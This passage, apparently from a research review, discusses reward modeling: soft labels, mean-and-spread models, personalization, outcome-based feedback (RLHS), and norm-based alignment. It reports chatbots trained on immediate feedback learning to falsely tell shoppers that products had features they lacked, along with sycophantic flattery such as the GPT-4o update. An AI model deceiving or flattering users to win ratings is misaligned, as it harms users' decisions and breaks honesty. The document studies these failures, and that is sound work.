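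loss = −0.75 × log P(A preferred) − 0.25 × log P(B preferred)

If 75% of raters prefer A, the soft-label loss is lowest when the reward model predicts a 75% chance of A winning, which corresponds to a score gap of 1.10. With a majority label, the loss would keep falling as the gap grew, so training would push the model toward certainty that A wins even though the raters disagreed. A soft label prevents this, but a single score gap still can't show why they disagreed.

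Most datasets have only one label per pair. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, tried to fill in the missing votes with an AI model. They had Llama 3 70B judge each pair ten times and turned the votes into a margin:

margin = |votes for A − 5| / 5

If ten AI votes split 10–0, the margin is 1, and if they split 5–5, it is 0. Training subtracts the margin from the gap between the two answers' scores before calculating the loss, which pushes the reward model to separate the answers further when the votes are one-sided. But the margin is the same whichever answer wins the vote. If all ten AI votes contradict the human label, training enforces that label more strongly, even though this is when it is most doubtful.

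To test the method, three people looked at 150 pairs of answers and estimated how many out of ten people would prefer each one. On the 50 pairs from datasets that the reward model had not trained on, the correlation between the model's predictions and these estimates rose from 0.377 to 0.488. With so few pairs, a correlation of 0.377 is compatible with true values from about 0.11 to 0.59. Testing both models on the same pairs makes the comparison somewhat more precise than this range suggests, but the gain could still be due to chance. The three people were also guessing what a population would prefer, and their guesses were not checked against a poll.

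### Predicting a mean and a spread

A reward model can represent disagreement more directly by predicting two numbers for each answer, its average value to people (the mean) and how much that value varies between them (the spread). If values follow a bell curve,

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((mean of A − mean of B) / √(spread of A² + spread of B²))

where Φ is again the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. A divisive answer can then have the same mean as one that everybody finds acceptable.

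Preference labels alone don't determine the means and spreads. Suppose A's mean is 1 point higher than B's and both spreads are 1. The formula predicts that 76% of people prefer A, and it gives the same prediction if all the means and spreads are doubled. The problem is worse in a typical dataset, which has only one comparison per request, so a single observed share has to determine two means and two spreads.

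Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, solve this with anchors, which are two fixed standards for judging each answer on its own. For example, a value above 0 might mean "acceptable" and a value above 1 "excellent". Let z₁ and z₂ be the points on a standard bell curve below which the shares of "acceptable" and "excellent" verdicts fall. Then

spread = (1 − 0) / (z₁ − z₂)

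mean = 0 + spread × z₁

If 84% of people find a reply acceptable and 50% find it excellent, z₁ is 1 and z₂ is 0, so the mean and the spread are both 1. If 69% find another reply acceptable and 50% find it excellent, z₁ is 0.5 and z₂ is still 0, so the mean is still 1 but the spread is 2. People differ more about the second reply, though they value both equally on average.

The researchers trained reward models on four datasets in which several judges had compared each pair. The table shows the results for two of these datasets with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. RewardBench is a standard reward model test, and PPE-P tests how well a reward model predicts people's votes.

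| Reward model | MultiPref labels, RewardBench | MultiPref labels, PPE-P | HelpSteer3 labels, RewardBench | HelpSteer3 labels, PPE-P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One score, majority labels | 75.9% | 57.1% | 77.7% | 60.3% |
| One score, soft labels | 71.7% | 59.3% | 79.4% | 60.9% |
| Mean and spread, no anchors | 73.2% | 57.7% | 78.7% | 60.3% |
| Mean and spread, anchors from DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 80.4% | 58.2% | 83.8% | 61.4% |

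Predicting a spread without anchors did not clearly help. Anchors raised RewardBench accuracy considerably but made little difference to predictions of people's votes. With the MultiPref labels, an ordinary reward model trained on soft labels predicted those votes best.

These results don't show that predicting a spread caused the improvement. To produce the anchors, an existing reward model or a DeepSeek model scored each answer, and the researchers applied two cutoffs to the scores. The anchored reward models therefore had information from another model that the ordinary ones lacked. A fairer comparison would give the same anchors to a reward model that predicts only one score. Since each answer's anchors came from one AI verdict instead of many people's, the predicted spread may also partly measure how hard that verdict is to predict.

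Fang and colleagues then used the reward models in RLHF and to pick the best of several answers. The anchored versions did better, and subtracting part of the spread from the mean further improved the selected answers. But they measured quality with UltraRM, another reward model, so the gains don't establish that users would benefit.

Subtracting the spread also means choosing which users to protect. In the earlier example of replies to a job applicant, the full rewrite had an average benefit of 6, but its standard deviation was 4.9 because it was useless to people with a deadline in minutes. Quick fixes had an average of 2.8 and a standard deviation of 0.6. Subtracting one standard deviation leaves 1.1 for the rewrite and 2.2 for the quick fixes. The assistant would avoid disappointing people in a hurry, but everyone else would lose a much more useful reply. When the spread is large, it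 might be better for the assistant to ask about the deadline.

Some disagreements don't follow a bell curve. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a reward model that predicts the probability of each rating on a scale, so it can represent an audience that mostly rates an answer either 2 or 9. The paper reports accuracy gains of 2.9% to 7.4% over earlier reward models, but the models compared differ in size and training data. On PPE-P, the best version of the new method scored 65.3%, below the 68.3% of an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model from DeepSeek. Accuracy at picking the preferred answer also doesn't measure whether the predicted split in ratings matches a real one.

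### Reward models for individual users

A reward model that represents disagreement still has to be turned into one answer for each user. Personalization lets the answer depend on who is asking. In one common approach, the reward has two parts:

reward(user, answer) = shared score(answer) + personal score(user, answer)

Gârbacea surveys several ways to adapt a model to each user. A developer can store a short numerical summary of each user's past choices, train a small set of extra parameters per user, or put the user's stated preferences in the prompt. The paper cites gains of 15% to 30% over non-personalized models on LaMP, a benchmark of tasks such as predicting the rating someone gave a product or the headline they wrote. LaMP measures how well a model imitates people's past behavior, which may or may not have been good for them.

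The main objection to personalized reward models is that they could amplify sycophancy. Suppose 70% of applicants prefer a candid reply about a weak letter and 30% prefer praise. A single reward model fitted to all their votes ranks candor first, and after heavy training the assistant is candid with everyone. Personal reward models would rank praise first for the 30%, who may be the applicants who most need to hear about their letter's faults.

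Gârbacea accepts that personalization risks manipulating users, creating filter bubbles and entrenching users' current values, and proposes "bounded" personalization within safety limits that apply to everyone. If those limits cover only dangerous content, personalized flattery remains possible. A stricter version could personalize length, tone and format but use shared standards for whether a claim is true or a letter is ready to send. This would make it harder to accommodate the devout user from the earlier example, because a religious reply differs from a secular one in more than style.

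There is little direct evidence on how serious the problem is. Neither OpenAI's reports on the GPT-4o update nor the five-day trial of personalized chatbots compared a personal reward model with a shared one. Such a comparison would need to measure false reassurance as well as satisfaction, because a chatbot that flatters each user would probably score well on satisfaction.

### Feedback after the consequences are known

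Personalization helps when preferences differ between users, but users still rate a response before they know its outcome. A job applicant, for example, votes before the employer replies. In *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), judges learned the outcome before giving feedback. Waiting for real outcomes is slow and could expose people to harm, so the researchers used simulated outcomes.

In the main experiment, a shopper needs a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot can see the features of three products, but the shopper has to ask. If none of the televisions has 8K resolution, an honest chatbot says so, and the shopper buys nothing. A dishonest one says that two of them do, and the shopper buys one and leaves satisfied. Immediate feedback rewards the false answer because the shopper's forecast of the outcome depends on what the chatbot said.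 Feedback given after the shopper discovers the real resolution favors the honest answer.

Liang and colleagues used a score they call utility to measure how well the purchase turned out. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product without the required feature scores −1. A suitable purchase scores the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so the cheapest suitable product scores 1. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters played the shopper and supplied 11,000 preference labels for each task. The researchers trained smaller Llama models with RLHF and DPO, using either immediate feedback or feedback after the simulated outcome. During training on immediate feedback, the simulated shoppers' satisfaction rose while their utility fell below zero. With feedback after the outcome, both rose.

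The researchers then recruited 200 people to use the trained chatbots in ten shopping scenarios. Participants rated the service after deciding what to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, and everyone gave a second rating.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the decision, from 1 to 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
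| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returned products | 64% | 23% |

A developer who compared the chatbots only by their first ratings would have seen no difference between them. Yet people who used the first chatbot did worse, on average, than if they had bought nothing. This is strong evidence that the timing of feedback can matter a great deal when an assistant knows facts that the user can't check.

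The improvement also carried over to some other tasks. On a test of sycophancy where lower scores are better, the original model scored 0.685, the model trained on immediate feedback 0.700, and the model trained on later feedback 0.667. These differences are much smaller than those in the shopping study.

Shopping is an unusually favorable case because the participant has one clear requirement and learns the result as soon as the product's features are revealed. A job applicant who doesn't get an interview, by contrast, may never learn whether the cover letter was the reason. The training labels came from an AI model playing a shopper, so the study doesn't show how immediate labels from paid raters would compare with later ones. Participants also had no real money at stake.

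For most advice, the main difficulty would be simulating outcomes well. Liang and colleagues argue that a simulator can contain errors without rewarding the assistant for misleading users, because the simulated outcome doesn't depend on what the assistant claims. But training can still exploit consistent errors. If the simulator wrongly predicts that employers like flowery openings, the assistant will learn to write them. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture outcomes that develop in several stages over a long time.

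### Expert criteria for emotional support

When nobody can simulate the outcome or wait for it, a developer can check for behavior that experts consider risky. Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) did this for emotional support in *What Users Cannot See*. Their team, which included a clinical psychologist, defined nine behaviors and sorted them into three groups. "Soothe" covers comfort, "Reframe" covers offering another way to see the situation, and "Endorse" mainly covers agreeing with the user's account of what happened and who is to blame.

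In one study, GPT-5.6 answered about 3,000 Reddit posts from people who were venting or seeking advice. It answered each post with no assigned role, as a close friend, and as a licensed therapist. Both roles made the answers more soothing. The friend endorsed the user's view more and reframed it less than the model did with no role, while the therapist did the opposite.

Next, 94 American adults without clinical training looked for the same behaviors in a sample of the answers. Two clinically trained raters had agreed on 30 instances of endorsement, and a majority of the lay raters spotted 18 of them (60%, plausible range 42% to 75%). They rated the friend and the therapist about equally helpful, averaging 2.87 and 2.78 on a scale from 0 to 4.

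The similar ratings are weaker evidence of a blind spot than the missed instances are. Across the full set of answers, the friend agreed with the user's interpretation of events only 13 percentage points more often than the therapist did. If the difference in the sample was similar, and each agreement raised an answer's rating by a full point, the friend's average would be only 0.13 points higher than the therapist's. The observed gap of about 0.1 is compatible with that, so lay raters may still reward agreement.

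The experts were an imperfect standard too, since their agreement on endorsement was moderate (kappa 0.40, with a plausible range of 0.04 to 0.64). Endorsement can also be right. If a user's boss did cheat her out of her wages, agreeing with her may serve her better than inviting her to see the boss's side. Chi and colleagues acknowledge this, but they did not measure what happened to any user.

Their criteria are therefore better for flagging answers for review than for scoring them in training. Two AI judges agreed fairly well with the experts' average ratings of endorsement (kappa 0.63 and 0.65), so a developer could apply the criteria to far more conversations than experts could read. Such a test might have caught a change like the GPT-4o update, which users' votes did not reveal.

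### Proposals for a well-being mode and longer horizons

In *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) propose that companies offer at least one mode trained and tested for users' long-term well-being. Users would opt into it, and ordinary preference training would remain the default for work such as coding and summarizing. Users could choose among a concierge who does what they ask, a collaborator who thinks with them, and a coach who challenges them. The assistant would briefly explain any pushback, and the user could always overrule it.

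Anderson and colleagues describe someone who keeps asking for reassurance about ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" may be a reasonable answer the first time. Repeated over several weeks, it can delay an honest look at the relationship, but a label on any single reply would not show this.

The paper suggests three kinds of training signal, each requiring more resources than the last. The first scores each reply for behavior that psychologists link to well-being, such as helping a user tolerate uncertainty. The second uses a model trained to predict a conversation's eventual outcome from its early part. The third comes from collecting outcomes over time and preferring conversations that ended in less regret or greater clarity. Follow-up surveys after days or weeks could first serve as tests and later, if they prove valid, as training data.

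Nobody has yet tested the full proposal, and measuring well-being would be hard. A trial comparing just two versions of an assistant would need about 6,300 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.05 standard deviations, whereas preference training compares many thousands of answers. Developers would need outcomes more directly tied to the conversation, such as whether someone regretted a decision, and would have to show that these predict broader well-being.

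Anderson and colleagues accept that follow-ups could become intrusive, and call for optional, minimal and privacy-preserving measures. They point out that companies already optimize for engagement and retention, which can also shape users' lives. If the mode is optional, the people who choose a coach may be those who least need one, so a company would have to invite users at random to know whether the mode helps.

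Denton and colleagues argue more broadly for judging assistants over conversations, months and years. They look to recommender systems, the programs that choose posts and videos for users. Platforms found that clicks were a poor guide to users' longer-term interests, so many turned to retention, meaning whether users keep coming back. But retention can also reflect a habit that users would rather break. A company that measured success by monthly subscriptions instead of thumbs-up votes could repeat this mistake.

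The paper proposes that developers treat short-term usefulness and long-term effects as separate objectives, find out where they conflict, and state openly whose welfare counts and over what period, rather than replace immediate preferences with one fixed idea of welfare. It does not offer a tested way to apply this approach. Long studies are expensive, an assistant's influence is hard to separate from everything else in a person's life, and the results usually arrive after the developer has finished the model.

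### Should people's choices have the last word?

These proposals raise a dispute that better measurement can't settle. One side regards people's own choices as the most legitimate guide to how an assistant should treat them. On this view, an adult who wants encouragement before sending a letter is entitled to it, and a company that withholds it for her own good is paternalistic. The company doesn't know her life, has its own commercial interests, and would apply its idea of a good life to hundreds of millions of people who never agreed to it. Gârbacea makes a related argument for personalization, that users should define their own values instead of having dominant norms imposed on them.

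This position is strongest where people disagree about values or taste. What it requires is less clear when one person's choices conflict. An applicant may choose the coach on Sunday because she knows she avoids criticism, then demand praise on Monday. Following her Sunday choice respects her ability to plan for herself, but it holds her to a plan she has dropped. Anderson and colleagues would let her overrule the coach or switch modes at any time. This strongly protects her against paternalism, but it also lets her avoid criticism whenever it becomes uncomfortable. They concede that a company can still steer people through default settings and mode names.

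Correcting an applicant's false belief about her letter is not necessarily paternalistic, because she may want praise only if it is accurate. Deciding that she can't cope with the truth would be more paternalistic.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences should not be the basic target of alignment, because people construct them from their values and reasons, some values can't be traded off on a single scale, and a preference can be morally unacceptable. It proposes instead aligning each AI system with norms suited to its role, such as the role of a good assistant. The people the system affects would negotiate and agree on these norms.

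Some critics of preference labels would still use reward models for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, planning a trip or solving math homework. People usually know how to weigh quality against cost or time against comfort in these tasks, so a single score can work well. Such scores become a problem when developers apply them to an assistant that helps with all parts of someone's life. A rater who says that one answer follows instructions better is judging its quality as an answer, not whether it is good for the user overall.

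For the applicant, a suitable norm might be that a good editor points out faults that could lose the writer a job and then lets her decide. The assistant can follow this norm without guessing her mood or having a theory of her welfare, and she can know in advance what to expect. Norms can also protect people outside the conversation, whom users' votes don't represent, such as a partner whose side of a quarrel the assistant never hears.

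Critics can reply that someone has to decide what the norms are. If stakeholders vote on them, the method still relies on preferences and still has to combine them, but at an earlier stage. If a company interprets them, it may present its own views as the duties of a good assistant. Users may also disagree about what such an assistant owes them, as a devout user and an atheist might. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues partly answer this by proposing many systems with different norms rather than one for everybody. Their paper sets out a research agenda and contains no trial showing that users fare better under negotiated norms.

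The two sides can agree on some cases. Respect for a user's decisions can be one of an assistant's norms, and most people would presumably choose an assistant that doesn't deceive them. The two sides disagree most when an informed user keeps asking for something that the agreed norms discourage, such as constant reassurance.

### Written principles and AI-generated labels

Developers already use a version of the norm-based approach when they have an AI model label answers according to written principles, as in Constitutional AI. This moves much of the judgment from raters to the people who write the principles.

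Written principles have several advantages over raters' preferences. The public can read and criticize a published principle, but can hardly do the same with the private reactions of thousands of raters. A developer who finds that raters reward flattery can write a rule against it without finding raters who dislike flattery. AI judges can apply the rule cheaply to many answers, and the developer can correct mistakes in a later version. The public can also help write the principles, as about 1,000 Americans did for those that Sana and colleagues used to evaluate their models.

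Like written principles, human labels let the company's views into training, because the company instructs the raters. Written principles make this influence easier to see if the company publishes them.

The case against having an AI judge apply written principles is that the few people who write them can gain a great deal of influence. A badly worded principle can affect all of the labels, rather than the small share affected by one rater's odd opinion. Principles are also often too vague to decide a case. "Be supportive but honest" doesn't specify how bluntly to criticize a letter, so the judge has to interpret the phrase using tendencies it learned from its training text and perhaps from earlier human labels. The people who wrote the principle may not notice how it is being applied.

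Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubted that language models could reason reliably about difficult moral questions by imitating people or criticizing their own answers. The studies they cited tested models from 2024 or earlier, and current models are far more capable. But better reasoning would not make an AI judge's principles more legitimate, and a judge that applies a bad principle more consistently does more harm.

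Judging replies against written principles doesn't by itself account for patterns that develop over many conversations. Denton and colleagues note that methods such as Constitutional AI still mostly judge isolated answers. An AI judge can rate a reply as honest, kind and respectful of the user's choices without any record that she has asked for the same reassurance every night for a month.
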